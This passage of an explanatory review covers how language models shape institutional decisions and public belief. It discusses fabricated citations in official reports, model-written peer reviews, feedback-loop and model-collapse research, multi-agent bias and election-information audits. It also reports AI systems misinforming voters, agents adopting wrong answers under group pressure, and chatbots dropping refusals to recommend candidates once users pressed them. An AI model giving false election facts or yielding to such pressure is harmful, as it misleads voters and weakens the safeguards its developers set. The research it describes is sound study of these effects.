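In the third case, a US presidential commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, published a report on children's health in May 2025. The report cited several studies that don't exist. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version. Journalists found traces of ChatGPT in some of the references, but officials didn't confirm that anyone had used it. People also invented and garbled references before language models existed, so a citation to a nonexistent study doesn't prove that a model was involved.

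Outsiders were able to find the errors in all three cases because a reference is specific enough for anyone with a library catalogue to check.

### When nothing is obviously wrong

Peer review of scientific papers shows how a model can affect an institution's judgments even when its output contains nothing made up. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, researchers score submitted papers and list their strengths and weaknesses. Senior reviewers use these reviews to help decide which papers to accept. A commercial detector classified about a fifth of the reviews for the 2026 conference as model-written.

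Abdulhai and colleagues chose about 9,000 papers that had one review classified as wholly human and one as wholly model-written. Both reviews concerned the same paper, so paper quality can't explain differences between the two groups of reviews. The researchers then had GPT-4o label the strengths and weaknesses that each review mentioned.

The model-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43, which is 0.3 points, or about 7 per cent, higher than the human average of 4.13. The study's summary reports a difference of a full point and its main text reports 10 per cent, but neither matches the averages. If a model writes one of a paper's four reviews, a 0.3-point difference raises the paper's average by less than 0.1.

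A shift that small affects few papers, and it wouldn't change the ranking if it applied equally to all of them. It matters when two papers are close to the cut-off and one has more model-written reviews. If two of one paper's four reviews come from a model and none of the other's do, the first paper gains 0.15 points for a reason unrelated to its quality.

The reviews differed more in what they discussed. Human reviewers were 58 per cent more likely than models to criticise a paper's clarity and 32 per cent more likely to comment on its relevance. About 17 per cent of human reviews praised clarity, compared with roughly 12 or 13 per cent of model-written ones. Model-written reviews were 136 per cent more likely to mention whether others could repeat the work and get the same result, and 84 per cent more likely to mention whether a method would work at a larger scale.

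These changes don't necessarily make the reviews worse. Many scientists think reviewers pay too little attention to reproducibility, so a model may be correcting a human habit. But human readers are better placed to judge whether writing is clear, because a model may easily follow a passage that confuses people. The study shows that the two kinds of review differ in their judgments, but it can't show which are more accurate because it has no independent measure of which papers deserved acceptance.

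The comparison is also limited because matching the papers doesn't account for differences between reviewers. Those who hand the job to a model may be busier, less expert or more generous than those who write their own reviews, and might have given different scores anyway. The detector and GPT-4o may also have made mistakes. Randomly assigning reviewers to work with or without a model would be a stronger test, but somewhat less realistic than studying reviews that people submitted under their own names to senior colleagues.

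In the essay experiment by the same researchers, people who had a model write much of their essay on whether money leads to happiness were 69 per cent more likely to take a neutral position than people who wrote alone. A fact-checker would miss this difference too. These heavy users weren't a random group, and people without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model write. But if the model caused even part of the difference, a council that asked residents for their views could receive many neutral letters from people who had made up their minds.

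Each letter or review would look fine on its own, and the researchers needed thousands of pairs of reviews to find that the model-written ones discussed clarity less often. Most organisations don't have two independent assessments of the same case, and few keep a record of which documents a model wrote.

### What a list of known cases leaves out

These incidents prove that a model's false output can get past experienced people and into an official document. They can't show how often it happens, because the number of known cases also depends on how hard people look. If D is the number of documents that organisations produce with a model's help, e is the share with a serious error, and c is the chance that someone finds and publicises such an error, the expected number of known cases is

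K = D × e × c.

Suppose organisations produce 100,000 such documents and 20 become known for serious errors. If half of all serious errors become public, about 40 documents have them, or 0.04 per cent. If only one in 200 becomes public, about 4,000 documents have them, or 4 per cent. The 20 known cases are consistent with both rates. Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate, across organisations, of either the rate of serious errors or the share that become public.

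The chance of discovery also depends on the kind of error. Imagine that 100 documents contain invented facts and 1,000 contain a misleading slant. If outsiders notice one in ten of the fabrications and one in 1,000 of the slanted documents, they will find ten fabrications and one slanted document. Fabrications would then outnumber slanted documents ten to one among known cases, even though slanted documents are ten times as common. Real detection rates are unknown, but they are unlikely to be equal, because an invented fact such as a football result is easier to check than a slant.

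Known cases also leave out most of the benefits. If Copilot had correctly named Chelsea and an officer had then called the Met, no committee would have held hearings about it. Journalists may also be more interested in a mistake by an AI system than in an equally serious one by an official. The false figure of 5,000 officers attracted less attention than the invented match, even though only the figure described the scale of the disorder.

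The Birmingham case became public because of unusual scrutiny. The ban was a national controversy, and Mann had already travelled to Amsterdam to find out what had happened there. The inspectorate obtained about 200 documents and held 20 interviews, and the watchdog has examined more than 600 pieces of evidence. Even so, the published findings don't identify which claims about Amsterdam came from Copilot.

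To estimate the error rate, researchers would have to check a random sample of official documents with similar care, including documents that nobody had complained about. Many documents from before 2022 would contain mistakes too, so researchers would also need a comparable sample from that period to tell whether language models had made official decisions less accurate.

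## Can models and their users entrench each other's mistakes?

A false claim in an official document can keep causing problems after the decision it influenced. Another document may cite the first, and a developer may train the next language model on both. People who consult that model may then see the claim again and take the repetition as confirmation. Researchers call this a feedback loop, because models influence people and then learn from what those people write or prefer. The worst outcome would be lock-in, a shared false belief that new evidence no longer corrects.

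### How confidence can outgrow the evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) makes the most explicit argument for lock-in. In its formal model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how high a river usually rises in spring. In each round, everyone makes their own observation, which is noisy but right on average. They also consult the same chatbot, which pools everyone's beliefs and broadcasts the result.

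Each person treats the chatbot's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes that person's earlier belief. The chatbot likewise treats people's beliefs, which it helped to form, as independent evidence.

The result depends on how confident each side becomes. Statisticians measure confidence as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate. When someone combines independent estimates, their precisions add up. Let each observation have a precision of 1, so that a person's own observations are worth t after t rounds. Let λ1 be the weight the chatbot gives to each person's confidence, and λ2 the weight each person gives to the chatbot's. A weight of 1 means accepting the other side's confidence at face value, and a weight of 0.1 means counting it at a tenth. If N counts the chatbot and N − 1 people, a person's confidence h and the chatbot's confidence a after round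 t are

hₜ = t + λ2aₜ₋₁

aₜ = t + (N − 1)λ1hₜ₋₁.

(The equations also give the chatbot one observation per round.) Substituting the second equation into the first gives

hₜ = t + λ2(t − 1) + (N − 1)λ1λ2hₜ₋₂.

The first two terms are evidence from the world, and they grow by the same amount every round. The last term is old confidence returning through the chatbot, and the loop multiplies it by (N − 1)λ1λ2 every two rounds. If this multiplier is below 1, the returning confidence fades and new observations keep their influence. If it is above 1, the returning confidence grows exponentially and eventually outweighs new observations.

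The threshold is therefore (N − 1)λ1λ2 = 1. With 100 people and one chatbot, N is 101. If both weights are 0.08, the multiplier is 0.64 and everyone's belief converges on the truth. If both are 0.12, it is 1.44 and everyone ends up permanently wrong. Qiu and colleagues also simulated the equations 15 times for each of three settings. With a multiplier of 0.9, the group's belief approached the truth, and with 1.1 it settled on a wrong value every time. At exactly 1, the group's belief still moved towards the truth, but the group became overconfident.

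This result applies to a person's aggregate belief, which combines their own observations with the chatbot's answer, and the proof in the appendix is about that belief. The theorem as printed makes the claim about each person's private estimate instead. That can't be right, because the private estimate is the average of the person's own observations and converges on the truth whatever the chatbot does.

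The theorem also covers any lasting error, however small. With weights of 0.12, the equations imply that an observation from round 51 has about one nine-thousandth of the influence of one from round 1. The final belief is about as accurate as an average of the first 11 rounds alone. With weights of 0.5, it reflects only about two rounds. If 100 careful people measured the river in those rounds, their lasting error might be trivial. It would be much more serious if the early observations shared a bias, or if the river changed later and people could no longer update their beliefs to match.

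### What lock-in depends on

Qiu and colleagues describe the threshold as fairly easy to cross, which is true if trust stays the same as the population grows. With a million users, weights of only about 0.001 would be enough. But they acknowledge that people tend to give each individual less weight in a larger group. If the chatbot averages its users' beliefs and is only as confident as a typical user, it gives each person a weight of 1/(N − 1). The population size then cancels out, and the threshold becomes λ2 = 1, where λ2 is the weight users give the chatbot. Lock-in would require them to give the chatbot's confidence more than its face value. The formal argument therefore depends on whether a chatbot that learns from more users also becomes more authoritative to each of them. Qiu and colleagues don't estimate either weight for a real product.

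The paper's appendix extends the result to trust that differs between people and changes over time, as long as trust changes slowly and the combined multiplier stays safely above 1. The extension doesn't cover a sudden loss of trust. If a scandal pushed the multiplier below 1 permanently, the inherited confidence would fade and new evidence would gradually regain its influence.

The argument also requires that neither side notices the double counting. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this problem on two small language models in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*. The models estimated the probability of a yes-or-no answer from a set of reports, and the prompt stated which reports repeated earlier ones. Models trained only to make such estimates were still swayed by repetition. Passing one report along eight times shifted their estimates enough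 to turn a probability of 50 per cent into about 73 per cent. Additional training to ignore repeats cut this shift by about 90 per cent, and the models still responded to new evidence.

Developers can therefore reduce double counting, at least when every report comes with a record of its origin, as the invented reports in the experiment did. But a planning officer who reads on three websites that a survey found no bats usually can't tell whether the sites checked the survey or copied one another.

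The last assumption is that nothing outside the loop corrects the belief. People in the formal model keep observing the river, but they never test the chatbot's answer and reject it. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people can learn for themselves or copy an AI that follows the population's average belief. The simulation reproduced Rogers' paradox, an old result in which copying, though easier than learning, leaves a population no better off in the long run because copiers depend on others to keep learning. The paradox disappeared when people whose copied answer failed could then learn for themselves.

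That kind of correction works only if people notice the failure. A farmer who plants on a flood plain because of a bad forecast will learn that the forecast was wrong when the field floods. A councillor who wrongly believes that no bats live in a forest may never learn otherwise. Lock-in is therefore more plausible for beliefs that have no visible consequences for the people who hold them.

### When pooling helps and when it harms

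A feedback loop can also improve beliefs. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies people who each start with one piece of evidence and then learn only from one another and from an AI trained on their current beliefs. Everyone eventually agrees, and the paper examines how close they come to the belief they would hold if they had pooled all the original evidence fairly.

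Conversation alone can distort that belief. Suppose two-thirds of people belong to a majority group, and everyone is five times as likely to have a link to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. By the paper's equations, the majority's evidence gets about 76 per cent of the influence on the final belief, rather than its fair share of 67 per cent. An AI that gave the minority's evidence more weight could correct some of this excess, but one with more than 80 per cent of its training weight on the majority would make the consensus worse. Giving extra weight to the minority can also backfire, because it may correct too much when the groups already mix well, and the loop may amplify it when they hardly mix at all.

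The speed of updating matters because developers rarely know how a society is connected or how much each group relies on AI. If the AI updates slowly enough, some mixtures of training data improve the consensus across a range of these conditions. If it updates too quickly, it learns mostly from beliefs it has just influenced, and practically no mixture improves the consensus across the whole range. A fast-updating AI could still improve the consensus in a particular society, but its developer couldn't rely on that happening.

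Search makes this result more relevant. Training a new language model takes months, while a chatbot that searches the web can find a page soon after someone publishes it. Search can therefore bring in both corrections and a model's own claims sooner.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that several specialised systems, each learning from people who know its subject, improve the consensus on every topic compared with having no AI. Replacing them with a single general system makes the consensus worse on at least one topic. This assumes that each specialised system has access to the right experts and has most influence among them, so splitting one chatbot into several brands wouldn't have the same benefit.

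### Evidence from a simulation and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues tried to reproduce their loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with opinions taken from a debating forum on Reddit. One of the four topics was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, every simulated person consulted an "authority", which was the same model with access to the group's opinions, then updated their own opinion. On all four topics, the group's opinions moved towards one end of a 0-to-1 scale, finishing near 0.1 or 0.9. Opinions on Ginsburg began evenly divided and were tightly clustered around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

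The instructions probably contributed to this result. They told the authority to choose one of the group's existing opinions, and told the simulated people that the authority was an expert. The simulated people also had to take an unambiguous position and were not allowed to call the issue complex. The simulation introduced no new evidence. Because the topics were matters of opinion, convergence on one view also doesn't show that anyone adopted a false belief.

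Language models may be poor substitutes for people in this kind of study. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 British participants who had read Reddit comments on three topics. None of the models reproduced the participants' initial opinions, and none reproduced how participants changed their minds when the models started from opinions they had generated themselves. Qiu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by starting their simulation with opinions from Reddit, but after the first round every opinion came from a model.

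The researchers looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the bottom and broad categories at the top. Conversations are more diverse when two concepts chosen at random tend to share only a very broad category rather than a narrow one. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' own messages.

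On that measure, diversity fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the older GPT-3.5. The researchers also checked whether the trend changed when the site switched to a newer version of either model. They had enough data for three switches, and the trend turned downward at all three. Most of their other measures gave the same result, but one showed an upward change after the last GPT-3.5 switch, which could have been chance.

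Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active users, controlling for the date, the user's language and several other differences. All six measures suggested that version updates reduced diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the main one was not. When they compared users with each other, heavier use went with lower diversity among the most active users but higher diversity among light users. They suspect that some light users found the chatbot unhelpful and left, which would distort that comparison.

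Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why these drops occurred. People may have moved some tasks from one model to the other, or found that a new version was good at a narrower set of jobs. Other events around the time of an update could also have changed what people asked about, and four months of GPT-4 data are missing. Even if a new version did change users' questions, there would be no feedback loop unless it had learned something from previous users.

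Even a real loss of diversity wouldn't necessarily mean that beliefs had become less accurate. According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), no one has yet studied the full feedback loop, in which AI systems make people's writing more alike and are then trained on that writing.

### Losing rare knowledge

People can also lose knowledge without anyone becoming too confident in a false claim. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024), Peterson argues that easily obtained answers about what is widely known could crowd out rarer knowledge. Suppose that 10 per cent of the accounts in a county's archives describe unusual floods, and a chatbot mentions only the common kind. If 80 of 100 researchers switch from the archives to the chatbot, accounts of unusual floods fall from 10 per cent of what the group reads to 2 per cent. The next flood defence could then be built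 too low, even if everything the chatbot told them was true.

Peterson's mechanism works only if people underestimate what they are missing. If the unusual cases are valuable enough, some people will make the extra effort to find them. Wright and colleagues found that newer models make more varied claims than older ones, which is also evidence against a steady collapse so far, although the models' answers are still less varied than web search results.

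*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) discusses a related model in which people rely on AI and put less effort into working things out. People who work out an answer themselves often produce something others can use, such as a published explanation. When they get the answer from an accurate AI instead, they don't produce that material. As people put in less effort, shared knowledge deteriorates, and eventually so does the AI that depends on it. In this model, collapse occurs only if people cut their effort sharply, and professional standards or curiosity may keep enough of them working to prevent it.

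*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) examines why people might keep using an AI even as its quality falls. It models a game in which workers either do a task themselves or hand it to an AI that gets worse as more people use it. When the mix of the two is stable, the drop in quality equals twice the cost saved. If human work costs 3 units and AI work costs 1, people stop switching only when the AI's work is worth 4 units less than a person's. Together they save 2 units and lose 4, so the group is worse off than if everyone had done the work themselves. The result assumes that heavy use makes the AI deteriorate that far.

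Model collapse is one way models and their users could entrench each other's mistakes. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that a model trained repeatedly on text from earlier models loses the rare parts of the original data and produces less varied output. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the severity depends on the data, the model and how the training is repeated.

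Chance alone can produce this loss. If a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents and a model reproduces it at that rate, there is about a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 new documents from the model will all omit it. If they do, and the next model is trained only on those documents, it has no way to recover the fact.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that developers can largely prevent this by keeping the human text and adding newer material to it. To see why, suppose a program fits a bell curve to 100 numbers, draws 100 new numbers from the curve, and repeats the process using only the newest batch. The expected variance shrinks by 1 per cent per round, so about 37 per cent remains after 100 rounds. If the program instead keeps every batch and fits each curve to all the numbers so far, the total expected loss of variance stays below 2 per cent, however many rounds it runs.

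*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in simulations of a shared online archive. The archive kept growing in size and quality with a moderate amount of AI-written content, as long as people also studied for themselves. It deteriorated when AI wrote most of the content and people relied too heavily on AI answers.

Old human text can preserve facts that models would otherwise lose, but it also preserves its writers' mistakes and lacks later discoveries. New human text can supply those discoveries, but the people writing it may have already accepted a model's claims. So a developer could exclude every document written by a model and still train the next model on earlier models' errors.

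### Biases that grow in the exchange

Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested part of this loop with human participants in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In one experiment, people looked at groups of faces and judged whether they were, on average, happier or sadder. Their answers leaned slightly towards sad. The researchers trained an algorithm on those answers, and its answers leaned further towards sad. Other people then became more biased after working with the algorithm.

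An algorithm can exaggerate a small bias even if it learns its task well. If people call an ambiguous group of faces sad 55% of the time, a program that always gives the most likely answer will call it sad every time. People's slight tendency to answer "sad" then looks like certainty to the next person who asks the program.

The same researchers found that an accurate algorithm improved people's judgments, so contact with AI doesn't inevitably increase bias. Qiu and colleagues object that experiments like these, in which people sort images into two categories, are very unlike ordinary chatbot use. The experiments show that a bias can pass from people to a machine and return stronger, but not how often this happens to factual beliefs.

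A bias can also grow when language models interact. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model play a game in pairs. Each copy, or agent, chose one of two words without seeing its partner's choice. Both gained 100 points if their words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent then saw what its partner had chosen, remembered its last five encounters and met another random partner. The researchers tried 11 pairs of words with four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

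Groups sometimes magnified a preference that the agents had at the start, and sometimes developed one that the agents didn't have individually. GPT-4o agents began roughly neutral between the words "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" about 60 per cent of the time, groups of ten 72 per cent, groups of 100 about 98 per cent and groups of 1,000 every time. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but chance averages out as groups grow, so a slight tendency in how the agents respond to past encounters determines the result.

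Interaction between agents could even reverse their preference. A single Llama agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Agents based on each of the four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", yet groups based on two of the models settled on "her" and groups based on the other two settled on "his".

The agents in this game were matching words, neither of which was true or false. All the agents in a group were copies of the same model, and they gained points only by agreeing. Unlike an agent that can look up a land registry, they had no outside source of information. Still, the experiment shows that testing one agent alone may not reveal how a group will behave. An office that plans to have 50 agents exchange drafts should be cautious about a bias test that used only one or two.

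In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 4,838 factual multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after other agents had argued for the same wrong answer. GPT-5's error rate rose from 17.6 to 36.0 per cent, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 20.5 to 28.7 per cent. When the other agents played complementary roles, such as an expert and a doubter who is eventually persuaded, the rates reached 41.6 and 45.9 per cent. The researchers designed these groups to mislead, so the figures show how vulnerable an agent can be but don't estimate how often ordinary groups go wrong.

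They also condensed the first kind of discussion into a short summary and asked the agent again with only that summary as background. Twelve of the 13 models still made more errors than they had alone, though usually fewer than during the discussion. The exception was GPT-5, with an error rate of 13.6 per cent. When one agent hands work to another, it may pass on only such a summary, so the second agent can receive a mistake without the discussion that produced it.

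## Has collective belief already shifted, and for better or worse?

Nobody seems to have shown that language models have made a whole country's beliefs more accurate or less accurate. Experiments show that a model can change a person's mind, and audits show how often its answers are wrong, but neither measures what the public ends up believing. The closest evidence comes from trials that test people's knowledge after they look something up, and the results are more favourable to chatbots than those of the audits.

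### From the laboratory to an electorate

Outside the laboratory, a message has to reach people before it can persuade them. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out that almost all research on chatbots and politics skips this step.

Suppose 10 per cent of voters ask a chatbot about a ballot measure, its answers raise support among them by 3 percentage points, and a third of that increase lasts until polling day. Support in the whole electorate rises by

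0.10 × 3 × 1/3 = 0.1 percentage points.

In a hypothetical town with 100,000 voters, 10,000 consult a chatbot, 300 of them change sides, and 100 still hold the new view when they vote. If those 100 would otherwise have voted for the other side, the margin changes by 200 votes. That could decide a very close contest but would go unnoticed in most others.

Figures from the United States give a similar result. The Spokesman-Review describes an experiment in which chatbots instructed to back a candidate won over about one in 25 American participants. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8 per cent of American adults used chatbots for information about that year's midterm elections. If all of them had talked to a chatbot like the one in the experiment, and a third of the effect had lasted, about 0.1 per cent of adults would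 have changed sides. Ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to back a candidate, so the real effect was presumably smaller.

The share of people exposed is uncertain. A September survey put it at one in five voters, and another, by the National Conference on Citizenship, at two in five adults. The surveys used different questions, and some respondents may have counted a single query about polling hours. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* found that information seeking, writing and document work account for 89.5 per cent of what users ask for in political conversations with AI. Many of those users never ask which side to support, although a request for information can still get a slanted answer.

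Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. They estimated that a campaign would spend $48 to $74 per persuaded voter with a chatbot, compared with $100 using traditional methods, but would struggle to get enough people to talk to the chatbot.

Repetition could make the effect larger. Suppose someone asks about the same issue every month, and each answer moves them 3 points in the same direction. If every shift loses two-thirds of its remaining strength each month, they never get more than 4.5 points from where they began (3 + 1 + 1/3 + …), and a month after the latest answer only 1.5 points remain. If a third of each shift is permanent instead, a year of monthly answers leaves them 12 points from where they began. If 10 per cent of voters do this, average opinion moves by 0.15 points in the first case and 1.2 in the second. The follow-up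 studies of persuasion suggest a result between these two. Twelve points is probably too high, because later answers will repeat arguments the person has already heard.

A slant in the same direction across many issues also does not cancel out. Suppose chatbots shift public opinion by 0.1 points on each of 40 issues. If each shift is equally likely to go left or right, the public's average position across the 40 issues typically moves by only about 0.016 points (0.1/√40), compared with 0.1 points if every shift goes left.

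Pollsters would miss either change. To reliably detect a rise of 0.1 percentage points in support for one policy, they would have to survey nearly 4 million people before the rise and another 4 million after it, and they still couldn't tell what caused it.

Different chatbots may also lean in opposite directions. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a test in which researchers ordered two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 per cent. The researchers used the programming interface, and the consumer versions at first declined to choose. If such slants appear in ordinary answers, their effects on average national opinion would partly cancel out, depending on how many people use each product. They would still increase polarization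 if conservatives preferred Grok and liberals preferred ChatGPT.

### What British voters learned

The British government's AI Security Institute has tested whether chatbots leave people better or worse informed about politics. Its paper *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* begins with a survey of 2,499 adults around the time of the 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users, or 13 per cent of all eligible voters, said they had used a chatbot to look for information relevant to their vote.

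The researchers then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice reform and vaccines. They researched two subjects, chosen at random, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the claims again. Participants came to believe the true claims more and the false ones less, especially on the subjects they had researched. The improvement was almost the same with either tool, even when the researchers told the chatbot to be more persuasive.

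This trial is better evidence about belief than an audit, because an error affects its results only if someone believes it. It also compares chatbots with what many people would otherwise use. But reputable sources have written a great deal about all four subjects. Someone who asks about a candidate for county office may get a much worse answer, and an average across popular subjects wouldn't show it. AISI also acknowledges that it studied only one country and a handful of models in short sessions.

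Rafael Batista, the Johns Hopkins researcher, said in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that users may "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". The trials count against part of this worry, because AISI's participants did learn something. But AISI doesn't report in its summary whether their confidence rose by more than their knowledge justified.

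### The American midterms

Before the vote on 3 November 2026, several groups tested chatbots' answers about the elections and reported very different error rates. In the test by Innovating for the Public Good, 5.1 per cent of answers contained a clear factual error, according to McQue. Of the answers to questions about how to vote, 13.9 per cent were wrong or out of date. In 5.9 per cent of answers, the mistake could have led someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step.

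Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, found at least one factual error in nearly 40 per cent of chatbots' answers about elections. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) points out that the news agency AFP, which reported the result, didn't say how many questions the company had asked or how it had scored the answers. Companies that sell evaluations also benefit when their evaluations find errors.

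Length alone could explain much of the gap between the two tests. If each claim has a 2.5 per cent chance of being wrong, an answer with 20 claims has about a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one error, while an answer with two claims has about a 5 per cent chance.

The kind of error also matters more than the overall error rate. Forum AI reported that Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November as the deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the true deadline. That mistake could stop someone from voting. Claude confused a North Carolina congressman with someone else and described him as a former school superintendent, which might not change anyone's mind.

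Researchers at Princeton University also tested whether ChatGPT would tell people whom to vote for. For CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), they had 160 people in five states with close Senate races question ChatGPT from their own accounts just before the election. In one question, participants named a priority, such as the cost of living, and asked whom to vote for. About a week after the election, the researchers repeated the test with 167 people, who asked whom they should have voted for. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) reports that ChatGPT named a candidate much more often the second time, usually a Democrat.

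Researchers at Yale University let about 2,500 regular chatbot users each talk to one of four chatbots however they liked. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, 36 per cent of them asked for help choosing a candidate.

| Situation | How often the chatbot recommended a candidate |
|---|---|
| Princeton, ChatGPT, before the vote | 2 of 576 answers (0.3%) |
| Princeton, ChatGPT, after the vote | 34 of 616 answers (5.5%) |
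| Yale, Grok, user had shared no political views | 14% of conversations |
| Yale, Claude, user had shared views | 40% of conversations |
| Yale, ChatGPT, user had shared views | 79% of conversations |

The Princeton and Yale results for ChatGPT before the vote differ greatly, probably because of how the questions were asked. The Princeton team sent one fixed question that mentioned a single priority, while the Yale participants could explain their views over several turns and ask the chatbot to match them to a candidate. NPR's reporters also found that an initial refusal didn't last. Four of five chatbots produced lists of candidates after the reporters said they were in a hurry. An audit that sends only one question can therefore badly underestimate how much advice people get.

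A recommendation doesn't necessarily distort beliefs. A voter who cares most about abortion rights may correctly learn from one which candidate shares their view. The Yale study didn't measure whether the recommendations were accurate or biased.

The Princeton team also measured how ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations affected its answers. Each person asked every question twice with memory on and twice with it off, and two other models rated the answers' political slant. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. On a seven-point scale, they were at least one point closer to that party 19 per cent of the time and at least one point further away 14 per cent of the time. After the election the shift was 0.08 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. Both reports are preliminary. If the effect is real, it makes a uniform national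 shift less likely but gives supporters of different parties slightly different accounts of the same candidates.

### What the result can and can't show

The Democrats won by a landslide, as many polls had predicted. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that the elections passed without major disruption. Campaigns and their allies had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, more than 90 per cent of it to support Republicans. Many of the Republicans they supported lost, and strategists quoted in NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) said the advertisements hadn't made much difference.

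Losing doesn't prove this, since those candidates might have lost by more without the advertisements. A result that matches the polls doesn't prove it either, because the autumn polls would already have included any shift in opinion during the summer. These analyses are also better evidence about AI propaganda than about reliance on chatbots, because an absurd video that appears between other posts is very different from an answer that a voter has asked for and trusts.

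### Traces in speech and science

Evidence of ChatGPT's influence is clearer in people's vocabulary than in any election result. Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development identified words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", and searched for them in recordings of hundreds of thousands of academic talks and podcast episodes. Use of these words rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release.

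ChatGPT is a likely cause, because few other events would have led speakers to adopt those particular words at that time. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT helped write, though this is less likely in spontaneous conversation. Others may have picked up the words from colleagues. People can start saying "delve" without changing their beliefs. The finding shows that models' habits can spread through a population, which is necessary for shared errors but far from sufficient.

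The evidence from science concerns what people study. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Hao, Xu, Li and Evans analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5 per cent narrower than other research, and scientists who cited the same AI-assisted work were less likely to engage with one another's work. Messeri and Crockett had warned of this pattern.

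The cause is harder to identify here. AI works best where data is plentiful, so scientists in those areas may adopt it more readily, and their work would cluster there even without AI. Ambitious scientists may also both adopt new tools and crowd into fashionable subjects. *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that the range of ideas in science was already growing more slowly than the number of papers. Much of the AI in the *Nature* study was also older machine learning, such as programs that classify images, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when researchers ask a chatbot what to study next.

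### The case that models improve belief

The best-known evidence of a benefit comes from an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, published in *Science* in 2024. They asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they found convincing. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to change their minds in a three-round conversation by responding to the evidence each person had given. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the drop was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false.

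Unlike most persuasion experiments, this one measured a factual belief, and the belief became more accurate. The change also lasted much better than the changes in political opinion in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Later experiments by the same group and its collaborators repeated the result. One found that the conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert, and another found that they didn't work when the model couldn't use facts and evidence.

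In later experiments by the same group, reported by Costello and colleagues in 2026, GPT-4o raised belief in a conspiracy theory when told to argue for it about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. Debunking had an advantage only when GPT-4o was told to stick to accurate information, which made it much less persuasive when arguing for the conspiracy theory but not when arguing against it.

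The arithmetic that makes harmful persuasion look small also makes these benefits look small, because few people who believe in a conspiracy theory will volunteer to have a chatbot argue them out of it. The benefit would be larger if ordinary chatbots corrected such claims whenever they came up. The Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, found that mainstream chatbots rebut common conspiracy theories about elections, according to UDN's *AI選戰 頻傳錯假資訊*. But in late October, Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI summaries all repeated a new allegation against a Senate candidate in Texas, which fact-checkers had just exposed as fabricated.

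Results for models as everyday fact-checkers are mixed. DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people news headlines with ChatGPT's verdicts. ChatGPT identified most of the false headlines, but on average people became no better at telling true from false. When it wrongly called a true headline false, they believed the headline less, and when it was unsure about a false one, they believed it more. The study used a much older model, and a better one would make fewer of these mistakes.

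People also have to take the fact-checker seriously. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, found that Americans who already accepted the scientific consensus on climate change were more likely to find ChatGPT's assessments credible, so the people with the most to learn may trust it least. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot asked an American participant to describe an image, and the participant replied, "I believe that was a good topic."

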